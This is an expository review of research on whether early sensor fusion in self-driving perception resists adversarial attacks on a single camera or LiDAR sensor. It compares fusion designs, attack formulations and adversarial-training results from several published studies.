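# Early fusion of sensors and resistance to attacks on a single sensor

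## What early fusion is and what is claimed for it

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. Its best-known use is in self-driving cars, most of which carry cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points). Neural networks turn the combined data into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Early fusion merges the data at or near the network's input rather than deeper in the network. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, reported that a detector built this way was harder to fool through one sensor than a detector that merged its data later. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, then fooled six fused detectors through the camera alone. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because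 the two groups define "early" differently.

The sensors deliver very different data. A camera produces a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. Its resolution is high, but it depends on outside light and so performs worse in darkness and glare, as Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, explained in a talk covered by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). LiDAR emits its own light and measures shape and distance directly, without colour. Radar sends out radio waves, and its returns are sparse but carry range and velocity and are hardly affected by fog or rain. Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a machine transcript of a December 2025 presentation by the American carmaker Rivian, lists five radars and eleven cameras with a combined 65 megapixels for the company's R2 model. It puts the output of a current automotive LiDAR at roughly five million points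 per second.

Some of this information is redundant. For example, a camera and a LiDAR both register a pedestrian at the kerb, so either could in principle correct the other. Other information is complementary, such as the colour of a traffic light, which only the camera registers and LiDAR data cannot replace. A second sensor can correct a disturbed one only where their information overlaps.

### Where the streams meet

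A pedestrian who steps off the kerb twenty metres ahead appears as a patch of pixels in the camera image and a small cluster of points in the LiDAR cloud.

In early, or input-level, fusion, the camera image and the LiDAR data are combined before the network processes either. One example is the model that Wang and colleagues call YOLO-Early, which builds on YOLOv4, a detector that finds all objects in an image in a single pass. The researchers project each LiDAR point onto the camera image and fill the gaps from the nearest point, which gives a depth map the same size as the image. A second map records how far each filled-in value lies from a real measurement. They add the two maps to the red, green and blue channels to make a five-channel image. A pedestrian is then a patch of pixels that each hold a colour and a depth, and the first layer of the network mixes the two, so no part of the network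 processes the camera image alone.

In feature-level fusion, each sensor's data first goes through its own network, called a backbone or encoder. The network outputs features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as an edge, a texture or an upright shape. One backbone turns the pedestrian's pixels into image features, and another turns her LiDAR points into shape features. The model then joins the two sets and passes them to a shared "head", which outputs a box with the label "pedestrian". Some models line up the features on a shared overhead map of the scene before joining them. Others use attention, which computes how much each feature should draw on each of the others. Cheng and colleagues found in 2023 that fusion models at the time mostly merged sensor data at this stage.

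Decision-level fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor. The camera and LiDAR detectors each detect a pedestrian with some confidence, and a later step, often the object-tracking software, reconciles the two detections. An attack on the camera leaves the LiDAR detection intact, but whether the car still registers the pedestrian depends on how much weight the later step gives to each detection. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, worked this way in the version that Cheng and colleagues describe.

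### One label, several designs

Papers disagree on what to call these designs. Wang and colleagues compare YOLO-Early with a model they call YOLO-Late, which extracts features from each sensor in a separate network and concatenates them just before the shared head. This is feature-level fusion, so their finding that "early" beats "late" applies to input-level versus feature-level fusion and does not cover decision-level fusion.

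Cheng and colleagues would classify both of those models as early fusion. They say that their attack targets "the early-fusion scheme", which for them includes data-level and feature-level strategies. Their data-level category covers models that enrich one sensor's input with information a network has extracted from the other, for example by turning image pixels into extra 3D points and adding them to the LiDAR cloud. This differs slightly from stacking raw channels.

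*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms twice, and the definitions do not quite match. The introduction equates early fusion with feature-level fusion. Later, the paper reserves "early" for models that concatenate raw inputs or low-level features, "mid-level" for models that process each sensor separately before merging the features, and "late" for models that keep the processing separate until near the output. However, its one example of late fusion, a depth-estimation model, concatenates radar and camera features after separate encoders, which is close to what YOLO-Late does.

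| Where the streams meet | Wang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or near the input | early | data-level, within the "early-fusion scheme" | early |
| After a separate feature extractor for each sensor | late | feature-level, within the "early-fusion scheme" | mid-level, in one case late |
| After a complete model for each sensor | not compared | decision-level | late |

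Companies use the term "early fusion" no more consistently. Rivian writes on its page about the December 2025 event that its cameras and radars supply data "feeding early fusion". But according to the Coconote transcript, the company's head of autonomy said at the event that the model encodes and projects each pixel, radar return and LiDAR return, then combines them in a geometric feature space, which reads like feature-level fusion. Waymo probably also uses feature-level fusion, since Electrek (2026) reports that each Waymo sensor has its own encoder before the data merge.

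Most published attacks on fusion target feature-level models. Zhou and colleagues found camera-radar models with input-level fusion, including one that adds radar as an extra image channel, but tested none because none was open source. Applying the attack results to input-level fusion is therefore an inference, as is applying Wang and colleagues' favourable result to the feature-level systems that companies describe as early.

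### What counts as an attack on one sensor

A single-sensor attack is a deliberate disturbance of one sensor's data while all other streams stay clean. Wang and colleagues give a general definition for any set of attacked sensors. For one sensor, number *i* out of *n*, it reduces to this:

$$\max_{\delta_i}\; L\big(f(x_1,\dots,\,x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i,\,\dots,x_n;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon_i$$

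Here *f* is the fused network with parameters *θ*, the *x* are the sensor data, and *y* is the true content of the scene. The loss *L* grows as the network's output moves away from the truth. The attacker looks for the disturbance *δᵢ*, within a budget *εᵢ*, that maximizes the loss. The mask *mᵢ* is one where the attacker may change the data and zero elsewhere. The other sensors' data stay unchanged.

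Wang and colleagues measure the size of a disturbance by its largest single change (the *l*∞ norm), so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a set budget. They run the attack on the whole input and again only inside the boxes around cars. The restricted attack represents something a person could do on a street, such as sticking an adversarial patch (a pattern optimized to make a model err) onto a vehicle.

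Other studies fit the formula less neatly. The patch attacks of Cheng and colleagues limit where the patch sits but let its pixels take any value. Zhou and colleagues apply fixed kinds of corruption, such as blur, at increasing strength, and do not maximize anything. Both are single-sensor attacks, but withstanding blur is an easier test than withstanding a pattern optimized against the model.

How well an attacker can optimize a disturbance depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the direction to change each input value slightly to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, the method Wang and colleagues use for both sensors, takes many small steps in that direction and brings the disturbance back within the budget after each one. A black-box attack doesn't use the parameters. Neither kind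 of attack is sure to find the worst disturbance within the budget, so a score measured under attack may overstate the model's robustness, usually more so in black-box tests.

Attack budgets for different sensors are in different units. For a camera, *ε* counts steps of colour intensity. For LiDAR, Wang and colleagues limit how many metres each point may move, and they use a separate symbol to stress that the two budgets are not directly comparable. If a detector loses more performance under the camera attack than under the LiDAR attack, its camera branch may be weaker, or the camera budget may allow a stronger attack. Comparing two models under the same attack on the same sensor avoids this problem, and much of the evidence consists of such comparisons.

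Detection accuracy is usually measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. A detector assigns a confidence to each box it reports. Lowering the minimum confidence required lets it find more of the real objects but also makes it report more false ones. Average precision summarizes that trade-off for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes, which for Wang and colleagues are cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Scores depend heavily on the task and data. YOLO-Early scored 0.361 on clean data in 2020, while the five fusion models for which Cheng and colleagues list published scores reached 0.654 to 0.699. However, YOLO-Early draws flat boxes on an image, whereas the five models place boxes in 3D space and were scored on a different dataset.

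When robustness is measured by mAP, "more robust" can mean a higher score under attack or a smaller drop from the clean score. A model with a higher clean score can do better on the first measure but worse on the second. Because mAP is averaged over many scenes, it barely changes when a detector misses one pedestrian, so Cheng and colleagues also report the confidence score of the single object under attack.

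### Three claims that often run together

In the same abstract, Wang and colleagues claim that a fused model withstands a single-sensor attack better than a model with only one sensor. They also claim that early fusion withstands such an attack better than later fusion, at least until developers train the models on attacked inputs (adversarial training). Some people make the much stronger claim that a fused system is safe as long as one of its sensors stays clean.

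These claims need different evidence. To compare fusion with a single sensor, a researcher needs a one-sensor model of otherwise similar design, and the result depends heavily on which sensor that model uses. Against a camera attack, a fused detector may well do better than a camera-only detector, but a LiDAR-only detector is unaffected because it does not use the camera. Adding a camera to it provides more information but also gives attackers another sensor to target. To compare early with later fusion, the researcher has to hold everything else constant, including the data and the attack. The safety claim is absolute, so one reliable attack through one sensor is enough to refute it for the system in question, however well that system does in the comparisons.

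The safety claim assumes that not all sensors are, or can be, attacked at the same time. Researchers wrote this assumption down only gradually. In *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to 'see' nonexistent obstacles*, an article that Route Fifty carried in March 2020, Mao and Cao said loosely that each sensor system "can serve as a check on the others", though none is immune. Their own work at the University of Michigan had misled LiDAR by spoofing, or sending it false signals. A year later, Yulong Cao and another group of co-authors, including Wang, spelled out the reasoning in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* in order to attack it. They wrote that fusion can improve security under this assumption because, in theory, it is always possible to rely on an unattacked sensor. They describe this as a belief that people generally hold, and as the reason fusion counts as a general defence. Cheng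 and colleagues repeat in the introduction to their 2023 paper that fusion is "recognized as a general defence strategy", and Cao's paper is one of the two works they cite for this.

That reasoning can fail at either of two steps. An attacker may reach every sensor with one object, as Cao and colleagues set out to show, or one sensor may be unaffected but the system may fail to rely on it, as Cheng and colleagues showed for the camera. Relying on the unaffected sensor may be "possible in theory", but it is difficult in practice because it is not known in advance which sensor will give false data. A consistency check, which compares data from different sensors, can reveal a conflict without showing which sensor is right. Miroslav Pajic, a co-author of a study of attacks on LiDAR, proposed using stereo cameras with overlapping fields of view to detect LiDAR data that do not match their own,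 Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The study's lead author, Spencer Hallyburton of Duke University, called stereo cameras "more likely to be a reliable consistency check", but added that nobody had sufficiently validated any software to decide whether the data agree or what to do if they do not. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla relies on cameras alone, uses the same difficulty to argue against having LiDAR and radar at all, asking "which one wins?" if they disagree with the cameras, in a post quoted by Futurism.

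Developers present multiple sensors as a safeguard, though mostly against dangers other than attacks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits the combination of cameras, LiDAR and radar with a "rich, redundant world view that no single sensor can replicate". In February, Waymo (2026) wrote that LiDAR and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" where raindrops, road grime or ice limit a camera's view. According to Electrek, Dolgov told an audience in August that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", which seems inconsistent with the company's own wording, though he may have meant only that each contributes all the time. Attackers differ from weather and dirt because they search for the input that does the most damage, but neither Waymo page makes a claim about them, and it would be unfair to hold the company to one.

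Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, argues for the opposite design. On its undated page *True Redundancy*, it criticizes other cars' sensors as often complementary rather than redundant. It describes two separate subsystems, one with only cameras and one with radar and LiDAR, that each build a full model of the surroundings. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says on the page that the vehicle can carry on if one subsystem fails, whereas a car with low-level fusion would have to stop. Mobileye sells the design it recommends, and the page reports no test under attack. Mobileye also argues that the reliabilities of the two subsystems can be multiplied, so that tens of thousands of hours of test data for each can replace hundreds of millions for a fused system. The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. That may be a fair approximation for dirt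 on a lens, but an attacker can choose a disturbance that affects both.

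## How a disturbance in one sensor spreads through a fused network

### Two sensors and one distance

A model without any neural network already shows most of what fusion does to an attacker's influence. Two sensors measure the distance to a parked car in metres. Their errors are independent and average out to zero. Sensor A is the better one, with an error variance of 1, against 4 for sensor B. The fused estimate is a weighted sum of the two readings:

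$$\hat d = w_A x_A + w_B x_B,\qquad w_A + w_B = 1$$

The weights have to add up to 1, or the estimate would be too high or too low on average. The estimate's variance is $w_A^2\cdot 1 + w_B^2\cdot 4$, which is smallest when each weight is proportional to one over the sensor's own variance. That gives weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and a variance of 0.8, slightly below A's variance of 1.

If an attacker adds a disturbance of size 1 to A's reading, the output moves by 0.8. The same disturbance in B moves it by 0.2. An estimate that used only the attacked sensor would move by 1. So fusion reduces the effect of the disturbance, but it helps least when the attacker reaches the sensor with the largest weight. An attacker who can reach only B has more influence on the fused estimate than on an estimate from A alone, which B doesn't affect.

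A designer who cared only about resisting attacks would choose equal weights, which keep the leverage at 0.5 whichever sensor is attacked. But the resulting estimate has a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the variance of sensor A alone, so training a network for accuracy on clean data does not favor equal weights.

An attacker needs a larger false reading to shift the output through a sensor with less leverage. Say the car is 20 metres away, both sensors read 20, and the attacker wants the output to be 40. A false reading of 45 from A or 120 from B would be enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that whoever controls a single input to any weighted sum with non-zero weights can force any output they like. They were writing about distributed training, where many computers send updates to a server and a faulty one may send anything,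 but the algebra is the same. They add that the server could cancel the faulty input by setting its weight to zero, if it could detect which input was faulty.

In practice, the size of the disturbance matters because a pixel has a maximum brightness and large disturbances are easy to notice. The difference between the two readings normally varies with a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres, so a gap of 100 metres is obviously wrong, while a gap of 4 metres could well be noise. A 4-metre disturbance to A moves the fused estimate by 3.2 metres, while the same disturbance to B moves it by 0.8 metres.

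The reduction in leverage also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because the same vibration shakes both sensors. The most accurate weights are then 1.25 for A and −0.25 for B. The estimate subtracts part of B's reading to cancel their shared error. Its variance is 0.875, which is still lower than A's alone, but a disturbance of size 1 in A moves the output by 1.25, compared with 1 if A were used alone.

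### Why the place of the merge does not matter in a linear model

An input-level version of the model computes 0.8 times A plus 0.2 times B in one step. A decision-level version makes a separate estimate from each sensor, then averages the two with the same weights. Both versions give the same output for every pair of readings, attacked or not. Adding linear encoders before the merge doesn't change this, because a chain of linear steps reduces to a single weight for each input. Any difference in robustness between early and late fusion must therefore come from nonlinearity, training or some other feature of the architecture.

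Real networks apply a nonlinear function after most layers, often one that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a camera signal *c* and a LiDAR signal *l* are each 1 if the sensor registers an object at some spot and 0 if it does not. A unit that computes max(0, *c* + *l* − 1) outputs 1 only when both sensors register the object, which no weighted sum can do. An attacker who controls only the camera cannot create a false object by raising *c* to 1 while *l* is 0, but can hide a real one by lowering *c* to 0, however clearly the LiDAR registers it. A unit that computes min(1, *c* + *l*) outputs 1 when either sensor registers the object, so the same attacker can create a false object but cannot hide one that the LiDAR registers. Sensitivity to agreement therefore helps against false objects but makes real ones easier to hide, which is what the camera patches of Cheng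 and colleagues were designed to do.

Training sets the weights. Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, trained networks to recognize a digit from a handwritten image and a spoken recording, with varying amounts of noise in each. Networks trained on fairly clear images and noisy speech relied mainly on the image, and their accuracy hardly changed as the test audio got worse. When the training images were noisier and the speech clearer, the networks' reliance shifted to the audio. Like the linear model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, these networks depend more on one input than the other. They learn to rely on whichever stream was reliable during training, and an attacker can target that stream.

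Moving the point of fusion usually changes other parts of the architecture too. For example, the YOLO-Late detector of Wang and colleagues has two backbones, while YOLO-Early has one. Adversarial training removed most of the gap in robustness between the two models without changing either architecture. This makes it hard to attribute the gap to the point of fusion alone.

### What concatenation does to the features

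Cheng and colleagues work through a small example to show why an attack on the camera can succeed at all. It concerns feature-level fusion. One backbone has extracted two image features, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and another has extracted three LiDAR features, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. The model concatenates them into a list of five numbers, and the next layer computes three fused features from that list:

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{i,j}\,a_j+\sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{i,2+j}\,b_j\qquad (i=1,2,3)$$

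Now a disturbance in the image changes the first image feature from *a*₁ to *a*₁ + Δ. The other image feature and all the LiDAR features stay as they were. Putting the new value into the formula gives

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i,1}\,\Delta$$

Each fused feature shifts by Δ times the weight that connects it to *a*₁. If those weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, a Δ of 2 shifts the three features by 1, −0.4 and 0.2. The LiDAR features are unchanged, but all three fused features have shifted, and everything after this layer is computed from them. A fused feature is unaffected only if its weight for *a*₁ is zero. Cheng and colleagues point out that the attack would also fail if the model concatenated only *a*₂ with the LiDAR features, so the damage depends on how the features are fused as well as on the weights.

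The derivation proves that a disturbance can reach every later feature. Whether it changes the answer is another matter, because later layers may damp the shift or amplify it. Cheng and colleagues trace this through the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to an input pixel *x*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}\,w_{k,j}\right)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

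Here the fusion weight *w* is multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the fused features and the image backbone's sensitivity to the pixel. A small camera weight therefore gives little protection if the backbone turns a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the features. The linear model had no backbone, so its leverage stayed below 1 when errors were independent, but a deep network's leverage can exceed 1.

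Recent theory turns the same quantities into guarantees. *SAGG* (2026) considers a classifier that has an independent encoder for each stream and adds up their contributions linearly. If an attacker disturbs only stream *v*, the classification cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta_v\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{2L_v}$$

The margin is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and *Lᵥ* limits how fast the scores can change as that stream changes. Halving *Lᵥ* doubles the disturbance that the classifier is guaranteed to withstand. If the attacker disturbs two streams with equal *L* by the same amount, the guaranteed limit for each is half the limit for one stream alone. The earlier *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) likewise derives a lower bound that depends on how decisive each stream is alone and how the model integrates them. The proof in *SAGG*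 requires each encoder to depend only on its own stream, so it gives no guarantee for input-level fusion.

The concatenation formula also applies to input-level fusion if the *a*'s are colour values and the *b*'s are depth values at the same spot. The first layer then merges them. In a convolutional network, each feature depends on a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, so a disturbance in one pixel affects only nearby features at first and spreads further with each layer. Attention can spread the effect across the whole scene in one step.

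Other designs pass the disturbance on more abruptly. Cheng and colleagues describe models in which an image network first finds the objects, and the system then selects the LiDAR points that lie in the matching direction. If an attack makes the image network miss a pedestrian, the later stage never receives the pedestrian's LiDAR points, even though the LiDAR recorded them correctly. Giving the LiDAR data more weight in the later stage cannot make up for this.

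### The arguments for and against merging early

The argument for early fusion is that it lets a network learn to detect agreement between sensors. The outline of a real pedestrian has both a change in colour and a jump in depth, while the outline of a pedestrian printed on a flat poster has only the change in colour. A first layer that receives colour and depth together can learn to respond only where both changes occur, at the resolution of single pixels. Separate backbones summarize each stream before merging and may discard the detail needed for this comparison.

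The experiment by Barnum and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of where fusion happens. They built a single recurrent convolutional network and set chosen weights to zero so that image and sound were combined in the first layer, in the second, or only in the fully connected layers at the end. They then added white noise to both inputs. Fusion in the first layer was always at least as accurate as fusion at the end, and it was more accurate than fusion in the second layer under most noise levels. They took this to suggest that immediate fusion "encourages the multimodal model to use both input modalities". They were also motivated by the fact that animal brains begin to combine the senses at a very early stage of processing, though this is not evidence about attacks.

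The exception is as important as the main result. Second-layer merging outperformed first-layer merging when the audio was much worse than in training and the image was fairly clear. Of the conditions tested, this is the closest to a single-sensor attack, because one stream is bad and the other is good. A network that has learned to use both inputs will still use both when one is bad. The experiment used simple digits and random noise, which is a milder test than an optimized disturbance.

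The opposing argument comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), who found in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that early fusion was notably less robust in preliminary experiments on video and sentiment data. Their explanation, which they call intuitive, is that when streams mix early, the attacked input repeatedly interacts with the clean ones and distorts the features the network extracts from them. Separate encoders mostly shield the clean streams from this. They also produce separate features that can later be checked for consistency, so the defence Yang and colleagues propose is meant for models with separate feature extractors.

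In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, shielding keeps the *b*'s intact but does not help with the *c*'s. It preserves clean information up to the merge, but the attack fails only if the layers after the merge use that information. Ordinary training on clean data does little to develop this ability, because the two streams never conflict in that data. Yang and colleagues' standard models had separate encoders but still failed under single-stream attacks.

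The two arguments are compatible, because merging streams early can both teach a network to detect agreement between them and expose the clean stream to the disturbed one. Experiments could show which effect is larger. If detecting agreement protects early fusion, some first-layer units should respond to matching colour and depth edges but not to either alone. Training the same network on slightly misaligned streams should also shrink early fusion's advantage, because the edges would no longer line up.

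A camera attack cannot change the LiDAR features of a two-encoder model, so showing that they stay the same is not enough to support the shielding argument. A better test would attack the model until it fails and then train a new output layer on the LiDAR features alone. If the new layer finds the object, those features held enough information and the old fusion layers failed to use it. If the shielding argument is right, robustness should also rise steadily as the merge moves deeper into an otherwise identical network. Barnum and colleagues' method would suit that test well, with optimized attacks in place of white noise. Wang and colleagues compared two merge points under such attacks, but they measured detection scores, which cannot distinguish between these mechanisms. Kim and Ghosh's 2019 theoretical analysis does not settle the question either, since its proof covers only logistic regression,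 according to Wang and colleagues.

### What a clean sensor can correct

Both arguments assume that the clean stream also contains the information the attacker has damaged, which is true of redundant sensors but not of complementary ones. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) describes a classification by Hugh Durrant-Whyte that adds a third kind, cooperative, in which combining the sources yields something more complex than either provides. In a car, "a pedestrian at 20 metres" is often of this kind because the camera supplies most of the evidence for "pedestrian" and the LiDAR supplies the distance, so damage to either stream spoils the statement.

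Complementary sensors cannot correct each other because nothing in one contradicts a false value in the other. Suppose a camera registers the colour of a traffic light and a LiDAR measures the distance to its pole. Any colour can occur at any distance, so if an attacker makes red look like green, "green at 30 metres" is as plausible as "red at 30 metres". No calculation on these two values, in early or late fusion, can expose the change. The rest of the LiDAR data may hold weak, indirect evidence of the colour, such as a row of stationary cars.

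When sensors are redundant, a false value from one conflicts with the readings from the others. Two sensors alone can't show which reading is false, but a third breaks the tie. If three sensors report distances of 20, 21 and 120 metres, the median is 21, and it stays between the two correct readings however extreme the false one becomes. Blanchard and colleagues state the general condition that the median is safe if fewer than half of the sources are corrupted. According to *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*, comparison and voting may detect a faulty reading and derive a corrected one from the remaining sensors. This assumes that the remaining sensors are right.

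Yang and colleagues estimated how redundant their data were by training models on one, two and all three streams. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the streams were a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from stereo images. For cars at medium difficulty, the single-stream models reached an average precision of 92.9, 87.0 and 88.3 out of 100, respectively, and the model with all three reached 93.5, so any one stream was nearly enough. Because the stereo depth map also comes from camera images, a pattern that misleads a real car's cameras could disturb two of the three streams at once. The experiments did not test this, because they altered each stream separately.

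Results were different on EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos of people cooking. A model using images, motion and sound named the correct action in 30.2 per cent of clips, but only 21.9 per cent without the images. Accuracy at naming objects fell further, from 42.1 to 31.4 per cent, because it is hard to tell from sound and motion whether someone is holding a carrot or a courgette. Yang and colleagues treat the two-stream score as the upper bound for a defence against an attack on the third stream, so even a perfect detector of the attacked stream would leave the model about a quarter less accurate at naming objects.

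A network can also fail to use redundancy in its data. Yang and colleagues found that their standard fusion models were vulnerable on KITTI as well, even though two clean streams held almost all the information needed for the right answer.

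## The camera and LiDAR study behind the claim

The claim that early fusion withstands single-sensor attacks better than later fusion comes mainly from one paper. Wang and colleagues posted a first version in June 2020 under another title, and its abstract ranked later fusion as more robust. In the final version, published in January 2022 at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, early fusion is more robust, but its lead is substantial under only one of four attacks, and only before adversarial training.

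### Four detectors and their clean scores

Wang and colleagues built two fusion detectors, YOLO-Early, which combines camera and LiDAR data at the input level, and YOLO-Late, which combines them at the feature level. They also built two single-sensor detectors, YOLO-RGB, which receives only the camera image, and YOLO-Depth, which receives only the LiDAR data. They trained both fusion models from scratch on driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on 202 frames.

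Training from scratch probably made the comparison fairer. Developers often start an image network from weights learned on many ordinary photographs, which have three colour channels. Such weights would fit the camera encoder of YOLO-Late but not a network with five input channels, so using them could have given late fusion an advantage.

| Detector | Where the sensors merge | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
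| YOLO-Early | at the input | 0.361 |
| YOLO-Late | after separate encoders | 0.350 |
| YOLO-RGB | camera only | 0.322 |
| YOLO-Depth | LiDAR only | 0.238 |

The camera contributes more to the score than LiDAR does. Adding LiDAR to the camera raises the score by 0.039 with early fusion and 0.028 with late fusion, whereas adding the camera to LiDAR raises it by 0.123 and 0.112. One likely reason is that all four detectors draw flat boxes on the camera image. These boxes have no depth, so LiDAR's main strength, measuring distance, doesn't directly improve the score. A detector that places boxes in 3D would depend on LiDAR much more, and an attack on either sensor could affect it differently.

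The single-sensor scores also serve as baselines for the fused detectors. A system that recognized every attack on the camera and switched to YOLO-Depth would score 0.238 however strong the attack was. If a camera attack lowers a fused detector's score below 0.238, the detector would do better without its camera. For attacks on the LiDAR, the baseline is 0.322.

### One clear win in four comparisons

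The researchers ran two attacks on each sensor, one on the whole input and one restricted to cars, for four comparisons. In the main experiments, they used white-box attacks and plotted each detector's mAP against the attack budget.

The fused detectors were usually more robust than a detector that had only the attacked sensor. Some of that lead existed before any attack, since YOLO-Early starts 0.039 above YOLO-RGB and 0.123 above YOLO-Depth. The LiDAR comparison especially favors fused models, because one that barely used the LiDAR would stay near YOLO-RGB's 0.322 under a LiDAR attack, while YOLO-Depth would start at 0.238 and fall.

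YOLO-Early was substantially more robust than YOLO-Late, the other fusion design, when the attack covered the whole image. The difference was nearly negligible under the car-region image attack and both LiDAR attacks.

The whole-image attack is also the hardest to carry out on a street, because it changes the sky, the road and the buildings along with the cars. An attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network. Wang and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic and think the car-region attacks are more likely to be physically possible. The abstract's claim that early fusion is more robust therefore depends mostly on the attack they consider less realistic.

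However, the near tie under the car-region attack may be partly due to the scoring. The mAP averages three classes, and an attack confined to the boxes around cars leaves most pedestrians and cyclists untouched. If early fusion protected cars somewhat better, averaging in the other two classes would shrink the difference. Separate scores for cars would show whether this happened.

The whole-image result may also have a real cause. Sensitivity to agreement between the sensors helps only against false objects, so it would matter most when an attacker can alter the background and create cars on an empty road. Inside the box of a real car, the attacker mostly tries to hide or distort the car. This would explain why early fusion does better only when the attacker can alter the background. The mAP is not enough to confirm this, because it combines false and missed objects in a single number.

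Wang and colleagues also ran black-box attacks on the Waymo data, computing a disturbance with full access to one detector and applying it unchanged to another. For the camera, these transferred disturbances did less damage than white-box ones. For the LiDAR, they were about as ineffective as the white-box attacks. Because the LiDAR attacks barely lowered any design's score, the near ties under them are weak evidence that the designs are equally robust.

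### A second dataset and a second architecture

The researchers repeated the YOLO experiments on KITTI and reached mostly the same conclusions. They took this as a sign that the pattern comes from the YOLO fusion models rather than the Waymo data.

In one noticeably different result, YOLO-Early was extremely robust against LiDAR attacks on KITTI. Wang and colleagues suspect that it used the LiDAR even less there than on Waymo. An attacker gains little by targeting a sensor that the network barely uses, but that sensor also cannot correct errors from the other one.

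The same suspicion makes the main result harder to interpret. If YOLO-Early makes little use of the LiDAR, clean LiDAR data is unlikely to be what protects it from attacks on the camera. The protection might come from having a single backbone or from a chance effect of training. A simple test would be to attack the camera while feeding YOLO-Early LiDAR data from an unrelated scene. If it still outperformed YOLO-Late, agreement between the sensors would not be the cause.

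The second architecture was AVOD, a 3D object detector. It is a feature-level model that uses separate networks to extract features from the camera image and an overhead map of the LiDAR points, then merges them. Its LiDAR input was especially vulnerable, unlike that of the YOLO models. Wang and colleagues think this could be because the overhead map preserves the displacement of every point, while projection and interpolation partly smooth out displacements in a depth map.

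The same movement of a LiDAR point can change a network's input much more in one format than in another. If a point on a car 20 metres ahead moves 10 centimetres further away, its value in a depth map changes from 20 to 20.1, or by half a per cent. In an overhead map with cells 10 centimetres wide, the point moves from one cell to the next, so one input drops to zero and another rises from zero.

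The YOLO models' apparent resistance to LiDAR attacks may therefore come largely from how the researchers prepared the data. It does not carry over to detectors that use overhead maps or raw points. AVOD adds nothing to the comparison between early and late fusion, because the study includes no input-level counterpart to it.

### Training against attacks on one sensor

At each step of adversarial training, the procedure computes a disturbance that raises the loss and then adjusts the network to answer correctly despite it. For a camera input *x*₁ and a LiDAR input *x*₂, the general form is

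$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2}\; L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1,\;x_2+\delta_2;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the training scenes and each disturbance stays within its budget. Training on one sensor fixes the other disturbance at zero.

Training on whole-image attacks made the camera-only detector, YOLO-RGB, more robust to such attacks, at least at smaller budgets. For the fused detectors, however, training on attacks against one sensor often lowered both the clean score and the robustness to attacks on that sensor. Early and late fusion performed similarly after the training, so YOLO-Early lost the advantage it had shown under whole-image attacks.

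The worst case was whole-image training, which was meant to protect the camera but reduced YOLO-Early's mAP on undisturbed data from 0.361 to 0.200. This left the two-sensor detector less accurate than YOLO-Depth, which uses no camera and scored 0.238.

Wang and colleagues explain this as a kind of overfitting to the attack, in which a network trained to handle changes anywhere in the image becomes too conservative. In one of their examples, YOLO-Late draws a very large box around a car after whole-image training. The box is safe in that it contains the car, but it no longer locates the car's edges, which a vehicle needs in order to drive past.

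Such boxes also lower the detector's score. In benchmarks, a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a car fills 100 by 50 pixels and a predicted box of 150 by 100 pixels contains it completely, the shared area is 5,000 pixels and the total area is 15,000, so the overlap is one third. Common thresholds are 0.5 and 0.7, so this prediction would count as both a missed car and a false detection.

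Training on attacks confined to the cars' boxes did less harm and was more effective. The LiDAR experiments show the same preference in milder form:

| Training attacks | YOLO-Early, clean mAP | YOLO-Late, clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.361 | 0.350 |
| LiDAR points of cars only | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| all LiDAR points | 0.301 | 0.295 |

After training on attacks against all LiDAR points, both fused detectors scored below YOLO-RGB's 0.322. If the training had only made them ignore the LiDAR, they should have scored about the same as YOLO-RGB, so it must also have damaged their use of the camera.

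Both kinds of adversarial LiDAR training clearly improved YOLO-Early's resistance to attacks on the whole point cloud. But against the more realistic attack, which was limited to points on cars, the detectors with ordinary training were quite robust, and every adversarially trained version did worse. A developer who judged the training only by the whole-cloud test would therefore adopt it, even though it weakened the detector against the more realistic attack.

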